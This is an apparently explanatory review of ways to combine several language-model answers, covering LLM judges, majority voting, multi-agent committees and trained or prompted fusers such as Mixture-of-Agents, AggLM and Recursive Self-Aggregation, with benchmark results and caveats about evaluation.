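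To test whether the judge does better only because it sees more correct candidates, the researchers built one pool for each of 12,184 questions, always with two correct candidates and six wrong ones. The judge's score still rose with the share of correct answers in the full set of candidates, and the halfway point was similar, at 12.2%, so the mix of candidates shown can't explain the pattern. When a model rarely gets a question right, its correct and incorrect rationales also seem to be harder to tell apart. Recognising a correct answer may be easier than producing one, but this advantage shrinks on the questions where it would be most useful.

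The halfway point was higher on Humanity's Last Exam, at 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones. The pattern also depends on which model wrote the candidates. When Mimo wrote them without reasoning, DeepSeek's score barely changed with the share of correct answers, presumably because Mimo failed many questions that were easy for DeepSeek.

The judge gained six points over the vote on questions with few correct candidates, even though its ordering was worse than chance on some of them. It scored below chance only where the share of correct candidates was very lowest, and the vote almost always fails on those questions anyway.

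In another test, on 713 pools in which wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones, the judge ranked the correct candidate higher in 68.4% of pairs when it saw both answers and rationales, 65.4% when it saw only the answers, and 65.5% when it saw only the rationales. Much of its skill probably comes from solving the question again, since a judge that sees only answers has to work on the question itself. But it also used the rationales, as its score fell to 48.2% when the researchers swapped them between candidates.

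### Discussion among agents

If a correct answer is in the minority, the agent that found it might be able to convince the others. Ji and colleagues tested this on the 2,450 medical questions, running each method three times with five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the "open committee", the agents answered separately, read each other's answers and evidence, and answered again. A judge then read everything and decided. In the "evidence board", a program pooled the evidence from five separate answers, and the judge couldn't see who had supplied it or how many agents backed each answer.

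| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of five | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Evidence board | 41.9% | 6.1 |
| Open committee | 42.2% | 10.7 |

The committee beat the vote by 1.1 points, using slightly more than twice the tokens. The board's 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Neither method was good at recovering a correct minority answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one agent had the right one, the committee reported the common wrong answer 73% of the time, and the board 60%. Hiding the number of supporters may have helped the board a little. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test of four communication layouts, more than 90% of runs stopped after one round under the standard rules. Forcing all six rounds used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single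 answer, with no consistent gain.

On the same medical questions, the judge's first choice from a fixed pool of eight answers beat the majority vote by 7.9 points. This result isn't directly comparable with the result for the discussing agents, because the pools came from more varied sampling, while the agents all ran at temperature 0. A committee of different models might also disagree more usefully than five copies of one model.

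A developer can also make popular errors less common before the vote. Li and Li gave a small Qwen model a word-sorting task and shuffled the input words differently for each call. Single-call accuracy hardly changed, but the vote's accuracy rose by 21.1 points because the model no longer repeated the same mistake. The benefit was smaller when the selection method already removed or merged repeated wrong answers. A developer can also train a fuser to recover minority answers, as in *The Majority is not always right* (2025).

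### Good scores overall, poor choices within a question

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings or another measure of quality across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose four candidates for one question have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same score. Best-of-N selection is then random, with an expected quality of about 0.74, although the best candidate has a quality of 0.90.

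Suppose we add a second, harder question, with candidates worth 0.40, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, and the judge gives 8 out of 10 to every answer to the first question and 3 out of 10 to every answer to the second. Across all eight answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with true quality. The correlation is this high only because one question got better answers than the other, and the scores don't help us choose between answers to the same question.

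Landesberg found a milder version of this in 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's.

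A more useful measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick),

with each term an average quality over all prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. A test of a judge should therefore use candidates as similar to each other as the ones it will face in practice.

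Rescaling the scores can't fix a poor ranking, since it leaves the order unchanged. Comparing answers in pairs can, though evidently not for every judge and task. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in small round-robin tests with four candidates, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with pairs for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

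Recovery varied widely by judge, from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The judges with higher correlations within prompts generally recovered more.

### From one flawed rival to several

A judge that can usually tell a good candidate from a flawed one may still fail when there are several flawed ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. They inserted a single fault into a report or the record of an agent's steps. In one report on crops, for example, they changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. The judge had to score the original higher than the altered version, and a tie counted as a failure.

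When comparing the original with one flawed version at a time, the best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of faults in reports. Accuracy fell in the best-of-N test, where the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once. The drop was largest for records of agents' steps, which are long and hard to compare, and smaller for final reports.

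Some drop is inevitable because the original has to win every comparison it faces, so one overrated candidate is enough to make the selection fail.

### A judge that did worse than no judge

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) reports a case in which using a judge lowered accuracy. A smaller model gave four answers to each question from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model chose among them. The judge's choice was right 10.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the smaller model's first answer and 20.0% for a majority vote.

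The test had only 30 questions, so those figures represent three, four and six correct answers, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In larger tests on other pools, the same judge beat the vote by 0.3 points on 300 HotpotQA questions and 1.0 point on 500 GSM8K problems, so the better-supported conclusion is that it added almost nothing.

The researchers then limited when the judge could overrule the vote. The judge's choice replaced the vote's answer only if the supplied documents contained the judge's choice but not the vote's answer. If they contained neither, the system could use a separately derived answer that did appear in them. With this rule, the system answered eight of the 30 questions correctly and never replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer. On the 300 questions, it scored 17.3%, compared with 15.3% for the vote and 15.7% for the judge alone.

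## How a language model fuses several answers into a new one

A fuser writes its own answer, so it can be right even when every candidate is wrong. That doesn't happen often, and much of what fusers do looks like selecting one of the candidates.

### One fusion call

To fuse the four answers to the shirt question, a program puts the question, the numbered answers and an instruction in one prompt. *The Majority is not always right* trains a fuser called AggLM. AggLM's instruction is to use the solutions as starting points, correct mistakes, fill gaps, combine useful ideas and finish with a complete solution, with a warning that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct. The model might then write that two candidates used 20% of the wrong price, that a third used the correct equation, 0.8x = 40, and that the original price was therefore $50.

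In symbols, the generator draws candidates y₁, …, yₘ from p(y | x), where x is the question, and the fuser draws a new answer from

q(y | x, y₁, …, yₘ).

Prompts differ in how much freedom they give the model. For open-ended requests, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, tell the model that some responses may be biased or incorrect and that it should not simply copy them. At the other extreme, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, ask the model to "identify one correct answer from the proposed candidates", which is close to ordinary selection.

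### Picking, merging and solving again

A fuser can reach a correct answer, such as $50, by picking the correct candidate and restating it, merging correct parts of several candidates, or solving the question again with the candidates as hints. The final text may look the same in all three cases.

One simple test is to check whether the fuser's answer was already among the candidates. Qi and colleagues ran this test on a trained 3-billion-parameter fuser that read five candidates per question. The table gives shares of all questions in four mathematics benchmarks.

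| Benchmark | Right, and in the pool | Right, but not in the pool | Wrong, with a right answer in the pool | Wrong, with none in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| MATH | 75.6% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 5.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Olympiad | 34.9% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 52.2% |

Nearly all the right answers were already in the pool of candidates. Even the small share counted as new is an overestimate, because when the researchers read those cases, most were formatting problems that had stopped their program from extracting an answer.

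When this fuser's answer matched one in the pool, it had probably picked that answer, although a model that solved the question again could reach the same one. The fuser's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing during training, and often it just repeated the template from the instructions. In a separate comparison, a version that gave its answer with no reasoning scored 53.9%, against 55.2% for the usual version. A model this small is unlikely to solve competition problems without any working.

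Picking a candidate cannot give the correct answer when every candidate is wrong. *The Majority is not always right* gives the example of a geometry problem where the candidates' answers included 15, 28 and 508. AggLM calculated 510, which matched no candidate. Its reasoning included the option of switching to 508, but it kept 510, which was correct. The researchers describe this as combining useful strategies from the candidates, but the printed reasoning could equally show AggLM solving the problem from scratch.

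A better test changes the candidates and keeps the question fixed. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took pools of eight candidates, four to seven of them correct. They swapped the final answers of right and wrong candidates so that the most common answer became wrong, but left the reasoning unchanged. If a fuser follows the reasoning instead of counting answers, it should lose little accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to 52 points for a prompted fuser and up to 64 points for one trained by reinforcement learning. Both apparently relied heavily on the stated answers, much as a majority vote does.

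### Mixture-of-Agents

Mixture-of-Agents is the best-known fusion system. Wang and colleagues call the models that write candidates "proposers" and a model that fuses them an "aggregator". In the first layer of the default version, six open models each answer the request. In the second, the same six models each read the request and all six answers, then write a new answer. In the third, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat reads the request and fuses the six new answers into the final response. This takes 13 calls in total. The models only exchange text, so the system needs no training.

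The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a grader based on GPT-4 compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with answers from an earlier GPT-4 model. Mixture-of-Agents had a length-adjusted win rate of 65.1%, against 43.9% for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat alone and 57.5% for GPT-4o, the strongest single model in the comparison. A cheaper version with two layers and a smaller final fuser reached 59.3%. On MT-Bench the advantage almost disappeared. The default system scored 9.25 out of 10, compared with 9.19 for GPT-4o and 9.31 for GPT-4 Turbo.

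Wang and colleagues also compared fusing with selecting by giving Qwen1.5-110B-Chat the same six candidates and having it either write a new answer or name the best one. The fused answers had clearly higher win rates. This suggests that fusion adds something, but the comparison has two weaknesses. A language model scored the results, and it may have favored more polished or complete text whether or not the content was better. The selection prompt also told the model to reply with only an identifier, so the selector could not write out any reasoning, while the fuser wrote a whole answer.

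The fused texts contained material from several candidates and overlapped most with the ones the grader scored highest. When asked to talk about the song "Smooth", Qwen took the collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana from Llama 3's answer, the 12 weeks at the top of the US chart from WizardLM's, and the mix of rock, pop and Latin music from its own. The merged answer received a preference score of 0.99, the same as WizardLM's answer alone, so a selector that picked WizardLM's answer would have done as well on this request. In another example, where no candidate scored highly, the fused answer reached only 0.33.

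Layers also delay the response, because the user sees no text until the earlier layers have finished and the last one starts writing. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer layers, since the first fusion brings the largest improvement.

### Training a fuser by reinforcement learning

A model that is only prompted to fuse answers has not been trained specifically for that task. AggLM trains a fuser on mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, generated 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, and the researchers divided each problem's solutions into 16 pools of eight. The fuser started as a copy of the same model.

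For each pool, the fuser writes eight new solutions. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes solutions that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the fuser learns nothing from them.

The researchers call a pool easy if its most common answer is correct and hard if it isn't. On an easy pool, the fuser can get the reward by repeating the majority's answer. On a hard pool, it has to choose a minority answer or write a new one, and it rarely succeeds. For training, they kept every hard pool and added one easy pool for every two hard ones, which gave 446,220 examples.

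On AIME 2025, a fuser trained only on hard pools scored 46.1%, and one trained with all the easy pools included scored 46.7%. Both were barely better than the untrained model, which scored 44.9%. Fusers trained with 5% to 50% as many easy pools as hard ones scored 48.7% to 50.0%, so the exact ratio mattered little as long as training included some easy pools but more hard ones.

The table compares methods on pools of eight solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

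| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| Best-of-8 with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 40.4% | 22.0% |
| Untrained fuser | 44.9% | 27.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| AggLM | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| Oracle selection | 61.4% | 44.3% |

AggLM raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.7% to 50.0%, but majority voting, which requires no training, accounts for about ten points of that gain. AggLM closed roughly a quarter of the remaining gap between the vote and oracle selection. On AIME 2024 its lead over the vote was smaller, at 70.7% to 67.9%. Each contest has only 30 problems. The researchers averaged over 16 pools per problem and four fused answers per pool, which reduces sampling noise but can't make 30 problems representative.

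Training the solver itself on the same problems raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 only from 35.7% to 37.2%, so the extra mathematics practice doesn't explain the fuser's gain. A single model trained both to solve and to fuse scored 49.4% as a fuser, so a developer may not need a separate fuser.

AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when the candidates showed little agreement, and it roughly matched voting when many agreed. AggLM also used fewer tokens to fuse an answer than the solver used to generate a candidate (about 3,200 versus about 10,600 on AIME 2025). On three of the four contests tested, fusing eight candidates beat voting over 16, with roughly half as many generated tokens.

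### A small fuser for a larger model

Developers can't retrain a model they can only reach through a company's interface, and retraining a large open model is expensive. A fuser needs only the candidates' text, so developers can train a small fuser without changing the generator. Qi and colleagues call this Sample Set Aggregation. They collected five answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K and MATH, and used 17,400 of these five-answer sets to train fusers with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

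A small model can fuse a larger model's answers because the larger model has already done the hardest part, working out the solutions. The small model gets those solutions in its prompt and mostly has to judge which to trust. Unlike a scorer that reads one candidate at a time, it also sees the whole pool, including how often each answer occurs.

| Method | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
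|---|---|
| One candidate | 45.5% |
| Untrained 3B model, prompted to combine the answers | 28.7% |
| Untrained 7B model, prompted to combine the answers | 43.8% |
| Majority vote | 49.7% |
| 7B reward model that scores each step | 53.0% |
| Trained 0.5B fuser | 54.7% |
| Trained 3B fuser | 56.1% |
| Oracle selection | 59.7% |

The untrained models did worse than a single candidate, so training mattered much more than size here, although Qwen3-1.7B, a more recent reasoning model, almost matched the vote on AIME 2025 without this training. The trained fusers also worked on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that was not used in their training. Voting over those answers scored 59.5%, and the 3B fuser scored 64.4%.

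AggLM also transferred to answers from Qwen3-8B, beating the vote by 8.4 points on HMMT 2024 but by only 1.0 on AIME 2025. Transfer to other subjects is less certain. Qi and colleagues found small gains over voting on two general question sets and almost none on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

### The best solver need not be the best fuser

The model that answers best on its own may not be the best fuser, as the AlpacaEval results of Wang and colleagues show. Each model in the table fused pools made up of one answer from each of the six proposers.

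| Model | Win rate alone | Win rate when fusing |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 45.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% |

WizardLM scored highest of these models on its own, but it gained only 1.6 points from the other models' answers, while Qwen1.5-110B-Chat gained 17.4. Llama 3 and Mixtral improved on their own answers by fusing but still scored below WizardLM alone, so using WizardLM's answer every time would have been better than fusing with either of them.

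Tang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement*, found the same on questions with an answer key. They tried six models as the fuser in a system of 15 open models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B alone was about eight points more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B, but Llama was four points better as a fuser. Better fusers also tended to score higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where Llama scored 90.0% and Qwen 83.7%.

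That makes sense, because a fuser has to follow its instructions through a long prompt full of other models' text. But six models are too few to establish a rule. When Tang and colleagues allowed longer outputs, they switched to QwQ-32B for programming because it worked better, although its IFEval score was well below Llama's. Developers should therefore test possible fusers on the task itself.

### Long prompts, lost answers and hidden errors

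A fusion prompt grows with both the number of candidates and their length, and the attention computation for reading it grows with the square of its length. Eight full solutions by Qwen3-1.7B to an AIME problem would total about 85,000 tokens, far above AggLM's prompt limit of 16,384. When the candidates come from reasoning models, the fuser therefore usually reads only the short write-up that follows the reasoning. The median write-up in the test pools of Wu and colleagues had 762 tokens. However, the fuser can't check steps that the write-up leaves out.

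More candidates can also make a fuser worse. Qi and colleagues' 3B fuser scored 56.1%, 58.5%, 59.1% and 56.8% with 5, 10, 15 and 20 candidates, even though coverage rose from 59.7% to 69.6%. AggLM handled longer prompts better. It was trained only on pools of eight candidates, but its accuracy generally kept rising with larger pools.

A fuser can also give a wrong answer when the pool contains a correct one. On AMC 2023, the pool contained a correct candidate for 75% of the questions, but the 3B fuser answered 30% of those incorrectly. Training on pools of eight candidates instead of five lowered its average accuracy. Qi and colleagues suspect that more repeated answers led the model to follow the majority instead of examining how the candidates differed.

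Agents produce even longer inputs, because each attempt includes a record of searches, web pages and code. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three teams of GPT-4o agents work separately on each task from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that need tools. A fuser then read every team's full transcript and answer, and wrote a final answer. On average, this solved nine more of the 165 tasks than a single team. It beat majority voting in many settings and did no worse in the others, so the transcripts probably contained useful evidence.

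The fuser still fell short of oracle selection. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to reasoning errors buried in long logs and to the use of text-only logs for tasks that involve images. When Qwen3-32B both ran the agents and fused their transcripts, it did no better than a single team because its long reasoning interfered with the fusion. When GPT-4o fused Qwen3-32B's transcripts instead, the system solved substantially more tasks. So it may make sense to use cheap models for the attempts and a stronger one for the single call that combines them.

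### Training on the candidates instead of reading them

The method that Wu and colleagues introduced keeps the candidates out of the final prompt. TTT-Consolidate (TTT stands for "test-time training") briefly trains the fuser on the candidates for each new question. It changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. If R is the set of candidates, the training minimises

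L = −Σ log p(next token of a candidate | question, the candidate's earlier tokens),

summed over every token of every candidate in R. After a few updates, the model receives the question alone and writes a solution.

On its own, this brief training would mostly teach the model to imitate the candidates, including their mistakes. The researchers therefore first prepare the adapter on about 13,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they run the brief training, measure how well the updated model predicts a good solution written by a stronger model, and adjust the adapter's starting weights to improve that result, so that training on flawed solutions leads to better answers. Working from pools of wrong candidates, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 5.0% on AIME 2026 without this preparation and 26.7% with it.

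The next table gives averages over ten mathematics and science benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B, with eight candidates per question.

| Method | All candidates wrong | At most three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 22.7% |
| Fuser trained by reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 22.0% |
| Prompted fuser, with extended reasoning | 13.0% | 25.8% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| No candidates, extended reasoning | 28.5% | 28.5% |

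The last row affects how to interpret the first column. When every candidate was wrong, the model did better when it ignored them and reasoned at length. The questions weren't all hard, because the researchers built an all-wrong pool for every test question by choosing wrong answers from 40 attempts, and about half of those answers came from the weakest of five models. A high score on these pools could therefore come partly from solving the question again.

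Further tests show that the candidates helped. On pools where every candidate was wrong, the prepared model averaged 7.5% with no training on candidates and 4.0% after training on candidates for other problems. Training a separate adapter on each candidate and taking a vote gave 11.7%, while training one adapter on all eight gave 22.0%. The larger gain from joint training is some of the best evidence so far that a model can combine partial reasoning from several failed attempts. In the test with swapped answers, TTT-Consolidate lost only 5 to 17 points.

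TTT-Consolidate also keeps its advantage when competing methods get as much computation. Voting over 18 candidates took about 1.5 times as much computation as TTT-Consolidate with eight candidates, but scored only 22.6% on pools with few correct answers. On one H100 processor, the brief training took 1.9 seconds and the whole fusion took 25 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for the prompted fuser with extended reasoning. Peak memory rose from about 16 to 22 gigabytes. The method requires access to the fuser's weights, though not the generators'. Wu and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and science questions with checkable answers.

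## Which candidates to pass to the fuser

A fuser can read every candidate, the few a ranker puts first, or a random subset. Reading them all is often impractical because full solutions are long and, as Qi and colleagues found, too many can lower a small fuser's accuracy. Filtering shortens the prompt and removes mistakes that the fuser might copy, but it can also remove the only correct candidate or leave only near-copies of one answer.

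Suppose one of eight candidates is correct and the fuser reads three. A random draw of three includes the correct candidate 37.5% of the time, so a ranker helps only if it puts that candidate in the top three more often. On the questions where correct answers were rarest, Ji and colleagues' judge placed correct candidates below wrong ones more often than not, so a top-three filter would probably do worse than a random draw on those questions. Where correct candidates are common, the filter rarely removes all the correct ones, but a majority vote already does well on those questions.

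### Ranking first, then fusing

LLM-Blender passes PairRanker's top three candidates to GenFuser, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the three texts and writes a new answer. On the MixInstruct test questions, with ChatGPT comparing the answers, Jiang and colleagues got these results:

| Answer | Average rank | Matches or beats Vicuna | Matches or beats OpenAssistant | In the top three |
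|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, the best single model | 3.90 | 62.8% | – | 52.0% |
| PairRanker's first choice | 3.20 | 54.8% | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| GenFuser's answer from the top three | 3.01 | 70.7% | 77.7% | 68.6% |

Fusion barely changed the average rank, but it helped a lot against the two strongest models, where PairRanker's own choices had been weak.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fusing. Jiang and colleagues built GenFuser by training Flan-T5-XL to write the reference answer to each question, given the question and three candidates. GPT-4 or ChatGPT had written about 93% of the reference answers, so GenFuser also learned to write like those models. Without this training, Flan-T5 came last among the 11 candidate models, with an average rank of 8.81. GenFuser scored 79.1 on BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference answer, while always picking the most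 similar of the 11 candidates would have scored 77.7. GenFuser therefore did more than copy a candidate, but a model trained to imitate the references would score well on this measure anyway.

ChatGPT's ranking of the outputs may have added to the effect, because ChatGPT also wrote most of the reference answers. Jiang and colleagues say they showed it the references during ranking, although the prompt they print has no place for them. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, a copy of Flan-T5-XL trained on the same answers without any candidates.

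Jiang and colleagues credit the ranking step for much of LLM-Blender's improvement. They point to an earlier summarisation system that fused unfiltered candidates and gained only moderately, but that system used different models on a different task. The paper does not compare fusing the top three candidates with fusing three random ones or all 11, or with other values of K, so LLM-Blender's success is weak evidence for top-K filtering.

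### Six models or six samples of one

Mixture-of-Agents is based on the idea that fusing answers from different models works better than fusing several answers from one model. Wang and colleagues tested this by having Qwen1.5-110B-Chat fuse either one answer from each of six models or six answers from a single model. The fused answers had a win rate of 61.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when the candidates came from different models, against 56.7% when they came from one. Using different models also gave a higher win rate with two or three candidates.

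In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six samples from WizardLM, the best of the six models on this benchmark, and got the opposite result. They call the single-model version Self-MoA. The table compares the two sets of results, all obtained with the same fuser.

| Candidates | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each of six models | 61.3% | 59.1% |
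| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat only | 56.7% | – |
| Llama 3 70B only | 60.6% | – |
| WizardLM only | 63.8% | 65.7% |

Li and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had used a weaker model for its single-model test. The 56.7% figure does match the one Wang and colleagues give elsewhere for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the only source of candidates. Wang and colleagues' own results for WizardLM already beat the mixture, so the two papers mostly agree. Six samples from a single model beat a mixture of strong and weak models when that single model is strong, but not when it is mediocre.

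A model's standalone score is an imperfect guide to how useful its answers are to a fuser. Llama 3 70B scored much lower than Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, but its answers were more useful.

Self-MoA also matched the three-layer Mixture-of-Agents with fewer calls, seven instead of 13. Part of the benefit came from having the fuser write a new response rather than choose among the candidates. On WizardLM's samples, the win rate was 65.7% when the fuser was prompted to write a new response and 60.2% when it was prompted to pick the most consistent one.

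AlpacaEval depends on a model grader, so Li and colleagues also used three benchmarks with answer keys: MMLU (academic knowledge), CRUX (predicting what short programs do) and MATH. They took three small models, each the best of the three on one benchmark, and tried 13 mixtures of six candidates. On each benchmark, fusing six samples from the model that was best at it beat the best mixture, by 0.1 points on MMLU, 0.8 on MATH and 3.75 on CRUX. On MATH, though, the best model scored 69.6% without fusion, and the best fused result was 69.8%.

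A developer has to know what kind of question is coming to use the right specialist. Li and colleagues therefore pooled the three benchmarks and assumed that the system couldn't tell them apart. Six samples from the best all-round model, a coding model, averaged 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other 11 did worse. A system that recognised each type of question and sent it to the specialist would have reached 62.7%, so choosing the right model for each question would have helped far more than mixing models.

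Mixing looks better when the models are about equally good. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4% alone and Qwen2 7B scored 66.2%. Fusing six Qwen samples gave 69.0%, fusing three from each model gave 70.7%, and fusing six Llama samples gave 71.3%. The mixture was only 0.6 points below the better single-model set, so a developer who couldn't tell in advance which model would work better would have lost little by mixing. In another test, Li and colleagues fused 30 Qwen samples in small batches, then added samples from a second model. Adding Llama samples raised accuracy by about two points, while adding samples from a model five points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

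### Measuring quality and variety

To compare the effects of quality and variety directly, Li and colleagues made about 70 sets of candidates for each benchmark by changing the mix of models and the sampling temperature, for more than 200 runs in total. They measured quality, q, as the average accuracy of the six sources, and variety, d, as the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains.

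The Vendi Score starts from a table of similarities between the n answers, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of that table after dividing it by n, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Six identical answers score 1 and six unrelated ones score 6. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of about 1.4.

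The researchers then fitted the fused accuracy t as

t = αq + βd + γ,

after rescaling q and d so that one unit is one standard deviation.

| Benchmark | α, points per unit of quality | β, points per unit of variety | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Both coefficients are positive, so at a given quality, more varied candidates gave better fused answers. Quality mattered more than variety on all three benchmarks, and the best results came from sets of high-quality, fairly similar candidates.

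These coefficients may not generalize, because all the sets reuse the same three models and the coefficients' sizes depend on how widely quality and variety happened to range among those sets. The Vendi Score counts both new mistakes and new correct methods as variety, so a measure of variety among only the good candidates might well be more predictive.

### Candidates that do more harm than good

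Giving a fuser weak candidates can produce worse results than giving it none. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave one fuser 200 questions from FRAMES, which need facts from several documents, and varied what else was in the prompt. The fuser saw only the candidates' final answers and had no documents. The candidates came from either a panel of three weaker models or a panel of three stronger models with much larger reasoning budgets.

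| What the fuser read besides the question | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One candidate, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three different candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With the weaker panel, the fuser did best when it answered the question itself without using the candidates, and passing it three different candidates gave worse results than passing it one. With the stronger panel, each additional candidate improved the results.

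The third row shows that the measured benefit of variety depends on the baseline. Using three different candidates instead of one repeated candidate added about three points with either panel. Using them instead of a single candidate lost almost four points with the weaker panel and gained almost seven with the stronger one. Repetition probably makes an answer look better supported, which helps if the answer is good. In a separate test, Kim found that varying only how often each answer appeared changed accuracy by eight points, though this doesn't establish why.

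Evaluations of fusers should include a run without candidates. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes such an evaluation, using sets of four candidates with zero, one, or at least two correct answers. For every set, the model also answers once from the question alone and once with only the candidates' final answers.

### Fusing random subsets, again and again

A fuser that reads four candidates at a time can use 16 if it works in several steps. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that does this with one model and no ranker. Its three settings are the population size N, the subset size K and the number of steps T.

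1. The model writes N candidates. This is the first population.
2. A program draws N random subsets of K different candidates from the population.
3. The model fuses each subset into one new candidate, and the N results replace the old population.
4. The program repeats the drawing and fusing until it reaches population T, then reports a random member of it. A majority vote would also work.

In most of the experiments, N was 16, K was 4 and T was 10. The subsets keep the prompts manageable, since four solutions at the 8,192-token limit already take up about 33,000 tokens. They also make it unlikely that a rare candidate is left out. Each candidate appears in four of the 16 prompts on average, and the chance that it appears in none is (3/4)¹⁶, or about 1%, whereas a top-four filter would discard 12 of the 16 candidates.

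The repetition amplifies the fuser's tendencies, good or bad, so whether it helps depends on what the fuser does with a mixed subset. Suppose 30% of a large population is correct and K is 3. If the fuser picks a correct candidate whenever the subset contains one, the correct share rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, after one round and to 96% after two. If all the wrong candidates agree and the fuser follows the majority, the share falls to 22% and then to 12%.

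With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, it mostly helped. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and Reasoning Gym consists of generated puzzles.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Reasoning Gym games | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 53.9% | 41.9% |
| One fusion of four answers | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 65.2% | 45.9% |
| Ten steps of revising one answer | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
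| Majority vote of 160 | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 65.2% | 48.2% |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 47.4% |

The majority vote is the fairest comparison for Recursive Self-Aggregation because it used the same number of generated answers, while the other two methods used far fewer calls. Recursive Self-Aggregation beat the majority vote by 12.5 points on HMMT and about five on AIME, but did slightly worse on the multiple-choice SuperGPQA.

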